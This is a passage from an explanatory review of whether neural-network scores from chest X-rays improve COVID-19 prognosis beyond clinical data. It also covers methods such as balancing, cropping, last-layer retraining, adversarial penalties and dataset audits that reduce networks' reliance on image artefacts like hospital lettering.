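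An image score with an AUC of 0.75 adds nothing to the clinical score if the correlation between them is 0.8, whereas an image score with an AUC of only 0.65 does add information if it is unrelated to the clinical score. A network that estimates age and heart disease will tend to produce a score that correlates strongly with the clinical score. So, to a lesser degree, will a network that measures pneumonia perfectly, because severe lung disease also lowers the oxygen level and speeds up breathing.

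How much the image adds depends on how good the clinical model is, so a study that leaves out blood tests can overstate the image's value. In New York, where the clinical model included vital signs and blood tests, the image added only 0.016 to the AUC for deterioration within 96 hours. In the Quebec study of ventilated patients, it added 0.08 to the AUC of a score based on age, sex and other illnesses.

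Researchers should also compare the two models' calibration and their net benefit, which shows whether better predictions would lead to better decisions. Net benefit requires a threshold t, the risk at which a doctor would act, for example by moving a patient to a closely watched ward:

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

Here n is the number of patients. At a threshold of 20%, t / (1 − t) is 0.25, so one correct warning offsets four false alarms. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients deteriorate. The clinical model gives 70 correct warnings and 230 false alarms, so its net benefit is 0.070 − 0.230 × 0.25 = 0.0125. Adding the image gives 72 correct warnings and 218 false alarms, for a net benefit of 0.0175. The difference of 0.005 is equivalent to five extra correct warnings per 1,000 patients with no extra false alarms. Both models are better than acting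 on nobody, which has a net benefit of 0, or acting on everybody, which has a net benefit of −0.125.

Adding an image can raise the AUC without changing the net benefit. This happens if the image only reorders patients whose risk is far from the treatment threshold, such as those at 2% and 5%, because the reordering doesn't change how the doctor would treat them.

### An image score among clinical data in Boston

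*Intubation and mortality prediction in hospitalized COVID-19 patients* (O'Shea, Li and colleagues, 2022) combined clinical data with the automated lung severity score that Li and colleagues had developed. Its prognosis models used data on 801 patients admitted to one Boston hospital system in March and April 2020. Of these patients, 243 had needed a breathing tube or died within seven days, and 65 had died within 14 days.

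The team used LASSO logistic regression, which penalises large weights and sets those of unhelpful inputs to zero. The AUC was 0.82 for both outcomes (0.79 to 0.86 for intubation or death, and 0.78 to 0.87 for death). The main article gives no AUC for the clinical data alone, so these figures do not show how much the image contributed.

The weights give some idea. They are standardised, so that each describes the effect of a typical difference between patients:

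| Input | Weight, intubation or death within 7 days | Weight, death within 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray severity score | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| Age | 0 | 0.58 |
| Heart disease | 0.61 | 0 |
| Lactate dehydrogenase (a blood marker of tissue damage) | 0.62 | 0 |
| C-reactive protein (a blood marker of inflammation) | 0.40 | 0 |
| Kidney function | −0.11 | −0.41 |
| Oxygen level | −0.18 | −0.03 |

An increase of one standard deviation in the X-ray score multiplied the odds of intubation or death by about 1.5 (e^0.43), even with the blood tests in the model, but multiplied the odds of death within 14 days by only 1.06. The X-ray score therefore seems to have added some information about who would soon need a ventilator but very little about who would die, which depended mainly on age and kidney function.

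Two details make the first result less secure. The team discarded the X-ray score for the 8.1% of patients whose film already showed a breathing tube, and used a statistical method to fill in missing values. The published totals suggest that these roughly 65 patients stayed in the analysis. If so, over a quarter of the 243 events had already happened when the film was taken. Also, films from 315 of the patients had been used to develop the severity score. Among the other 486, the same type of model had an AUC of 0.81 for intubation or death and 0.77 for death.

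### With and without the image in Michigan

Sun and colleagues made the comparison directly in 3,310 patients admitted to the University of Michigan's hospitals between March 2020 and March 2022, 590 of whom died there. The clinical data covered age, sex, smoking, 29 chronic or acute conditions, neighbourhood and vital signs. From the X-ray taken closest to admission, a program calculated 1,311 measures of brightness, texture and shape, and the team kept those most closely linked to survival.

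In one study, researchers trained five kinds of prognosis model on 80% of the patients, tested them on the rest, and repeated this 100 times. They measured accuracy with the C-index, a version of the AUC that accounts for when patients die. Adding the X-ray raised the C-index by between 0.005 and 0.020, depending on the model. The most accurate model, an average of the other four, gained 0.007 overall but more among older and sicker patients.

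| Patients | Number | C-index, clinical data | C-index, clinical data and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,310 | 0.803 | 0.810 |
| Aged 65 or under | 1,976 | 0.806 | 0.811 |
| Over 65 | 1,334 | 0.711 | 0.736 |
| Seven or fewer conditions | 1,679 | 0.842 | 0.850 |
| More than seven conditions | 1,631 | 0.720 | 0.742 |

The team suggest that a young patient can often compensate for diseased lungs and an older one cannot, so the same X-ray is more informative in an older patient. The image also has more to add because age, one of the strongest predictors, separates patients less well when they are all over 65. A gain of 0.025 is more useful here than one would expect from the overall figure, because doctors were probably least sure about these older patients.

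The comparison may understate what the image adds in the emergency department, because some of the clinical data came from diagnosis codes that staff confirmed after admission. A doctor there would have had less information than the clinical model used. But the comparison may also overstate what the image adds, because the clinical model included no blood tests, which might have supplied some of the same information.

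It is also uncertain whether the gain came from the lungs. The team did not outline them during image processing and analysed AP and PA films together. One measure linked to higher mortality, the film's median brightness, could reflect pneumonia, the patient's build or the view.

Sun and colleagues compare their result with that of an Italian study of several hospitals, in which accuracy ranged across methods from 0.68 to 0.76 with clinical data alone and from 0.75 to 0.77 with images added. The images improved the weakest method considerably but made little difference to the best one.

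### Few promising models use an X-ray

*Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues, 2020) reviewed prediction models of every kind and was updated four times. The final version, from 2022, covers studies published up to February 2021. It assesses 381 new prognostic models and 225 tests of existing ones on other patients. The reviewers rated 545 of these 606 (90%) at high risk of bias, 32 as unclear and 29 (5%) at low risk. The most common fault was too few patients, and half of the new models had been developed on 414 or fewer. Calibration plots were available for about a quarter of the models.

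The reviewers identified eight models as promising. Four, called QCovid, estimate the risk of hospital admission or death for people in the general population from age, ethnic group, deprivation, body mass index and existing illnesses. The PRIEST score, for emergency departments, uses vital signs, age, sex and how active the patient normally is. The other three are for hospital patients. Two of them, Carr's and Xie's, use age, oxygen levels and blood tests. The third, the ISARIC4C Deterioration model, is the only one of the eight that uses a chest X-ray, and its only input from the X-ray is whether the lungs show white areas, which a doctor can judge without a neural network.

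This suggests that good prediction is possible without an image network. It doesn't show whether such networks would add anything, because the main comparisons often left them out. *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19*, which tested published models on patients from many studies, excluded all algorithms based on imaging. Wynants and colleagues advise researchers to add new predictors to an existing model instead of building another from scratch, which takes more data. They also ask for tests of calibration and net benefit. Researchers could follow this advice by replacing the yes-or-no X-ray item in the ISARIC4C model with an image score.

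### When blood tests are late or missing

Supporters of image models can reply that doctors often have to decide without a full set of clinical data. *Predicting clinical outcomes among hospitalized COVID-19 patients* (Galanter, Rodríguez-Fernández and colleagues, 2021) provides good evidence for this. It tested ten clinical models on 207 patients at the Chicago hospital that treated the hospital patients in the study by Pyrros and colleagues. On average, the models could give no prediction for 27% of patients because a blood test was missing. The best model, with an AUC of 0.89, needed only age, lactate dehydrogenase and C-reactive protein, but 31% of patients lacked at least one of these.

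X-ray results were missing too, for 10.6% of the same patients. The basic tests were more complete than either, with only 1% of patients lacking a white blood cell count. In Boston, most of the routine blood results that O'Shea and colleagues used were available within two days for at least 95% of patients. That does not show how many doctors had them in the first hour, when an X-ray might already be available.

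Even in the first hour, the value of a chest X-ray depends on what it adds to what staff can learn by talking to the patient and taking vital signs. *Development and validation of a prognostic model for early triage of patients* (An, Oh and colleagues, 2021) describes models developed without imaging on 5,596 Korean patients and tested on 445 others, 39 of whom needed critical care or died.

| Information used | AUC for critical care or death |
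|---|---|
| Age, sex and symptoms | 0.827 |
| The same, with existing illnesses | 0.833 |
| The same, with vital signs | 0.851 |
| The same, with blood tests | 0.864 |

Without the blood tests, the AUC was only 0.013 lower. Most patients in the Korean development group recovered without needing oxygen, so they were probably easier to rank than patients on a hospital ward. The blood tests were also basic cell counts, and leaving out more informative tests might lower the AUC further. Even without blood results, a doctor would still have the patient's age and vital signs as well as the X-ray.

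In poorer countries, the X-ray may also be missing. *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission* considered 144 models for use in low- and middle-income countries. It dropped 94 because the available data lacked inputs they needed, such as imaging or blood values, or had them for fewer than a fifth of patients.

The case for using the X-ray is stronger for patients whose medical history is unknown, such as someone who arrives confused and alone. In the hospital group of Pyrros and colleagues, 18% of patients had a recorded RAF of zero, which could mean that they had no relevant illness or that the hospital had no record of one. A network that recognised an enlarged heart could give staff information they did not have. To find out how often this helps, researchers could compare the net benefit of predictions made with and without the X-ray, using only the information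 available an hour after each patient arrived.

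## Whether reliance on artefacts can be reduced

Developers can reduce a network's reliance on artefacts but usually can't eliminate it. In the most detailed experiment, reported in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) trained networks on films in which heart failure and older age always went together. Changing the training method raised the AUC from 0.66 to 0.84 on patients for whom the two were unrelated. Cropping films to the lungs has made much less difference at new hospitals. Most of this evidence comes from detection models or from other diagnoses. Bae and colleagues used cropping and brightness matching in prognosis models, but tested the models only at the hospitals that supplied the training films.

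| Stage | Remedy | Kind of model in the main tests | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing patients | Balancing outcomes within each hospital and view | Pneumonia and heart failure | Fewer usable patients |
| Preparing films | Erasing lettering | Recognition of the view | Occasional damage to the lung image |
| Preparing films | Cropping to the lungs | COVID-19 detection; prognosis, without new hospitals | Loss of the heart and chest wall |
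| Preparing films | Matching brightness | Prognosis, without new hospitals | Possible loss of signs of disease |
| Training | Retraining only the last layer | Heart failure | Needs a related task without the shortcut |
| Training | Penalising features that reveal the source | COVID-19 detection | Possible loss of signs of disease |
| Auditing | Measuring how informative and visible each attribute is | Skin lesions, clinical notes, intensive-care records | Covers only recorded attributes |

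### Balancing outcomes within hospitals and views

A hospital's typeface helps a network predict outcomes only if outcomes differ between hospitals. Developers can remove that difference from the training data. Suppose again that Hospitals A and B each supply 100 patients, of whom 30 deteriorate at A and 10 at B. Discarding 67 of the 90 patients at B who did not deteriorate would raise B's rate to about 30% as well, but would remove a third of the data.

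Weighting keeps everyone. Each patient's loss counts in proportion to

weight = (overall rate of the patient's outcome) / (rate of that outcome at the patient's hospital)

The overall rate of deterioration is 20%, so patients who deteriorate get a weight of 0.67 at A and 2 at B, while those who do not get 1.14 at A and 0.89 at B. Each hospital now contributes the equivalent of 20 patients who deteriorate and 80 who do not, so using the typeface no longer lowers the loss. Weighting reduces precision because ten patients at B now carry half of the weight given to patients who deteriorated. Together, the 40 patients who deteriorated provide about as much information as 30 equally weighted ones would. The hospitals need to share only their outcome rates to calculate the weights, so a federated project such as EXAM could use this method without moving any X-rays.

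The pneumonia experiment by Zech and colleagues is good evidence that balancing works. Of their five training groups, the one with equal pneumonia rates at both hospitals produced the network that did best at a third hospital system. But Jabbour and colleagues doubt that resampling will scale to many institutions, particularly where data are scarce or nobody knows in advance how common the disease will be. For example, if 4,000 patients come from ten hospitals, each with two views and two types of machine, the 40 groups average 100 patients each. With a 10% rate of deterioration, a typical group has ten patients who deteriorate, and some groups will have none, so weighting cannot balance them.

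A balanced model also needs recalibrating before use, since it has learned from data in which both hospitals had a rate of 20%.

Balancing by view is harder to justify than balancing by hospital, because the view can carry clinical information. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, balancing would prevent a network from learning that patients with AP films are at higher risk. Developers who want to use this information can balance the films and then add the view as a separate item in the final risk formula. Doctors could then see how much the view contributes, and a hospital that takes bedside films of everyone could leave the view out.

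### Original files and automated quality control

Balancing requires a record of how each film was taken. Hospitals store X-rays in DICOM format, which includes a header with details such as the manufacturer and the view. Public collections have often released X-rays as ordinary image files without the header. The original files may also contain a look-up table, which converts the stored values into the brightness a radiologist sees on screen.

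*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (Selby, González Solares and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoQC, a free set of tools from the AIX-COVNET collaboration, whose members wrote the Cambridge review. The team developed it on films from Britain and the Valencia region of Spain and tested it on three other datasets. Across development and testing, they used one film from each of 21,862 patients at 39 centres in seven countries.

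AutoQC applies the look-up table, erases lettering, crops empty borders, corrects rotated films and flags for review any film with an unsuitable view, shape or quality. Applying the look-up tables made films from different manufacturers more alike on every measure of brightness variation the team calculated. The program erases lettering by inpainting, which fills the area with a plausible continuation of its surroundings.

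| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Lettering and other annotations | Removed entirely from 88.5% of films, partly from 2.3%, not at all from 0.4%; 8.9% had none |
| Damage to the lung image | 0.47% of films, where the program mistook jewellery or metal on clothing for annotations |
| Cropping | Applied to 57.2% of films, with no inappropriate crops found |
| Finding poor-quality films | Detected 34.0% of them and correctly passed 96.7% of the others |

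The program completely removed the annotations from about 97% of the films that had them. Its detection rate for poor-quality films was low because of films with scratches or missing pixels, which were especially common in one public dataset. Without those films, it detected every film that was blurred, too low in contrast or otherwise badly exposed or framed.

One of the standard header fields gave the view for only 56.5% of 22,274 films, and 2.9% of those entries would have labelled a side view as a frontal one. A developer who balances data by view should therefore check the view on the film itself, by eye or with a neural network.

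Selby and colleagues also tested whether erasing text changes what a network learns. They trained some networks to recognise the view on original films and others on films without text. The networks trained on originals were significantly less accurate on films without text, so they had relied on the lettering to some extent. The networks trained without text did well on both kinds of film. The experiment did not include a model of disease or outcome, so the effect on prognosis is unknown. Erasing letters also leaves the fine texture that Dack and Dai's networks used to identify a film's source.

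AutoQC took about 17 seconds per film on a system with 100 processors. At that rate, 20,000 films would take about four days, which is manageable for a research team.

### Cropping to the lungs and standardising contrast

Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models*, measured how cropping affects model performance at new hospitals. They trained ten published detection model designs on 20,515 examinations from the British national database, excluding hospitals in the Leeds area. They tested the models on 11,204 cases from Leeds and 852 films from Granada in Spain. They also trained a second version of each of the three best designs on films cropped to a rectangle around the lungs.

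Cropping did not help in Leeds, where the best network had an AUC of 0.78 with whole films and 0.77 with cropped ones. In Granada, the same network had an AUC of 0.71 with whole films, and cropping slightly improved two of the three designs. Cropping also did not remove differences between groups of patients. For example, the networks still missed a larger share of infected women than of infected men.

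The cropped networks may still have learned something more specific to COVID-19. When Harkness and colleagues counted other kinds of pneumonia as positive too, the best network's AUC dropped to 0.75 with whole X-rays and 0.71 with cropped ones. They interpreted the larger drop with cropped X-rays as a sign that the cropped version was better at separating COVID-19 from other pneumonia.

Cropping may have changed so little because a rectangle around the lungs still contains the heart, the effects of posture and the texture left by the machine. Borders may also have contained fewer clues in this database than in collections that took infected and uninfected patients from different places. Bassi and Attux (2022), in *Covid-19 detection using chest X-rays*, used a mixed collection of the latter kind and blacked out everything outside the outline of the lungs. On 150 films from places that had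 supplied no training data, the AUC was 0.917 with the lungs alone and 0.906 with whole films. Estimated accuracy was 76.1% and 71.7% respectively, but the intervals overlap widely.

That test also allowed shortcuts. All of its COVID-19 films came from Hannover and all the others from Stanford, so a network could still score better by recognising the source. The team had also obtained the Hannover films from the same public repository as the COVID-19 training films, and the two sets may have shared features.

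Another detection study, *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, argues that accuracy on lung-only films is more realistic, because a network that sees the whole film may learn features unrelated to the lungs. By this reasoning, cropping can be worthwhile even if it lowers accuracy at the training hospital. Cropping would be more useful if it also improved accuracy elsewhere, but in these two studies that gain was small or absent.

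Fewer studies have measured the effect of contrast standardisation. Matching brightness slightly raised the AUC of Bae and colleagues' prognosis network at the two hospitals it was trained on, but it is unclear whether it would help at a third. Inconsistent processing can create a shortcut. When Jabbour and colleagues blurred some films slightly more than others, a network could distinguish between two settings with an AUC of 0.73 to 0.98, depending on the pair. Developers who clean their images should therefore apply the same steps to every film, whatever its source.

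### Retraining only the last layer

Jabbour and colleagues first measured how well networks could identify a patient's sex, body mass index and age from one examination. They used films from 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure at a Michigan hospital, along with the public collections MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. The networks identified sex with an AUC of at least 0.96 in all three datasets. For a body mass index of 30 or more, which only the Michigan data recorded, the AUC was 0.91. The networks separated older from younger patients with an AUC of 0.90 in MIMIC-CXR and 0.95 in CheXpert, but 0.72 in the Michigan data, which had far fewer films to train on.

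The team then built training sets with an artificial shortcut. In one, every patient with the disease was female and every patient without it was male, or the reverse. In the test patients, sex and disease were unrelated. For pneumonia, the AUC was 0.53 after training on such data from MIMIC-CXR and 0.63 with CheXpert. Networks trained on similar numbers of films without the link between sex and disease reached 0.78 and 0.82, respectively. The MIMIC-CXR network trained with the shortcut had learned almost nothing about pneumonia that helped when sex no longer predicted it.

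The remedy separates learning to describe a film from learning to predict the diagnosis. The score can be written as

z = w · e(X) + b

where e(X) is the list of 1,024 features that the network extracts from film X, w holds the weights of the last layer, and b is a constant. The team first trained the whole network to recognise 14 findings in the public collections. They next trained it to recognise pneumonia in the Michigan patients, among whom pneumonia was not linked to the shortcut. Finally they froze e, discarded the old last layer, and used the biased heart failure data to set only w and b. The biased data could therefore change which features counted, but could not create new features for recognising age or sex.

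The table gives the AUC for heart failure in 111 test patients. Each column shows a separate experiment in which the column's attribute coincided with heart failure in the training data.

| Training method | Age | Sex | Body mass index | Race | Pacemaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers, after everyday photographs | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| All layers, after public X-rays | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
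| Last layer only, after public X-rays | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Last layer only, after public X-rays and pneumonia | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The full method did better than ordinary training on every attribute, but freezing the features did not always explain the gain. For sex, pre-training on chest X-rays accounts for 0.12 of the 0.14 gain. For body mass index, most of the improvement came with freezing. The test group was small, so the figures are imprecise. In the age experiment, the full method's AUC was 0.84, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.73 to 0.92.

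The networks also continued to use the shortcut. After the full treatment, their heart failure scores still separated men from women with an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.92 after ordinary training. Sex and heart failure were unrelated in the test patients, so a model that did not use sex should have an AUC close to 0.5. Frozen features can still contain information about a patient's sex, and the last layer can use that information.

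The blurring experiment allows a cleaner comparison because the team could vary the shortcut without changing the patients. The AUC was 0.82 when blur was unrelated to heart failure. When blur coincided with heart failure and was easy to recognise, the AUC was 0.53 with ordinary training and 0.69 with the full method, which recovered about half of the loss. When the blur was hard to recognise, the method recovered the whole loss, raising the AUC from 0.62 to 0.82. The method therefore worked less well on the shortcut that was easier to recognise. In a hospital's films, such shortcuts might include lettering and breathing tubes.

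For prognosis, developers would need a first task that is related to the outcome but not to the suspected shortcut. Jabbour and colleagues found that a slight link between the first task and the shortcut did little harm, but the benefit largely disappeared for the easier blurs as that link became nearly perfect. Labels for lung findings might work as the first task when the suspected shortcut is hospital lettering. They are less suitable when it is the X-ray view, because the view is linked to those labels. A severity score used as an intermediate target has the same weakness.

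Gourdeau and colleagues also used frozen features in their prognosis model for ventilated patients, but only because they had few patients, so their study does not test whether freezing reduces shortcut learning.

### Penalising features that reveal the source

Adversarial training attacks a known shortcut directly. A second network tries to identify the hospital from the first network's features, and the first network's training formula includes a penalty whenever it succeeds:

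feature loss = outcome loss − λ × hospital loss

The hospital loss is the second network's cross-entropy, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training alternates between the two networks, with the second becoming better at identifying hospitals and the first changing its features to make this harder. Disentangling methods have a similar aim. *Deep learning models for COVID-19 chest x-ray classification* (Robinson, Trivedi and colleagues, 2021) proposed one for detection models. It encourages a network to learn features of the lungs and penalises it for learning others.

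If all the positive films come from one hospital and all the negative ones from another, "which hospital?" and "which diagnosis?" have the same answer for every film. Two equally capable networks would then have the same loss on both questions, and the formula becomes

feature loss = (1 − λ) × outcome loss

Training still rewards the network for learning the typeface if λ is below 1, and for hiding everything that predicts the disease, including haze in the lungs, if λ is above 1. No value of λ makes the network keep the haze and drop the typeface, because nothing in the labels distinguishes the two.

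The overlap is only partial in prognosis data, but it can still cause problems. Suppose that haze appears in every patient who deteriorates and in nobody else. In the earlier example, 30% of hospital A's films and 10% of hospital B's would then show haze. Haze alone would identify the hospital with an AUC of 0.60, so the penalty would discourage the network from using it.

Developers can avoid this by having the second network compare only patients with the same outcome. Among those who deteriorate, haze is equally common at A and B, so only the typeface helps the network identify the hospital, and only reliance on the typeface is penalised. This version also requires every hospital to have patients with each outcome. Most prognosis datasets would meet that condition, but the early detection datasets did not.

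### Auditing a dataset for shortcuts

A developer has to know which shortcut to balance or penalise. In July 2026, ICT Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* reported that researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration had built a tool to find such problems in training data. The tool is called G-AUDIT (Jerusalem Post, *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*), and *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. An earlier version, *Data AUDIT* (2023), found nearly imperceptible artefacts that its developers had inserted into medical images.

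G-AUDIT gives each recorded attribute, such as age, hospital or machine, two scores. Utility measures how much the attribute reveals about the label Y:

utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute A is known. In the two-typeface example, these are the average losses calculated at the start, 0.500 without the typeface and 0.468 with it, so the utility is the difference, 0.032. In the example of 1,000 patients, the utility of the view is 0.063. Drenkow and colleagues also adjust for chance and for the number of categories, so their published scores are on a different scale. Detectability measures how well a network can recover the attribute from the image. An attribute with high utility and high detectability is a likely shortcut.

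The team tested the tool on 25,331 images of skin lesions, 5,201 extracts from health records and tables of data on 34,386 intensive-care patients, but not on chest X-rays. In the skin images, the year and the picture's original height and width were the most suspicious attributes, ahead of age, sex and skin colour. Picture size can indicate which camera or clinic an image came from, and a network could still recover the original size after the team had resized every image to the same dimensions.

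The intensive-care test involved predicting death, but it used neither images nor COVID-19 patients. The most detectable attributes included missing measurements, certain drugs and the use of a ventilator. To estimate the possible harm, the team added an artificial marker that was always visible, linked it to death to varying degrees, and reversed the link in the test data. When the marker was as informative as some of the real attributes, the AUC fell by up to 0.2. This is close to a worst case, because few shortcuts are perfectly visible and a new hospital would rarely reverse one completely.

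Mount Sinai's *New AI Tool Addresses Accuracy and Fairness in Data* describes how the developers of a different tool, AEquity, applied it to a chest X-ray dataset. AEquity mainly addresses unfairness between groups of patients rather than the effects of lettering or X-ray machines.

A prognosis team could run G-AUDIT on hospital, view, machine and ward before training a model, but the result would depend on the records. Files in the British national database often fail to mention that a machine was portable, so an audit there would underestimate how strongly the use of a portable machine is associated with the outcome. The audit also cannot determine whether an informative attribute is a shortcut. For example, the AP view might score highly at a hospital that reserves bedside films for the sickest patients. Drenkow and colleagues leave it to clinical experts to judge whether a model should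 use such an attribute.
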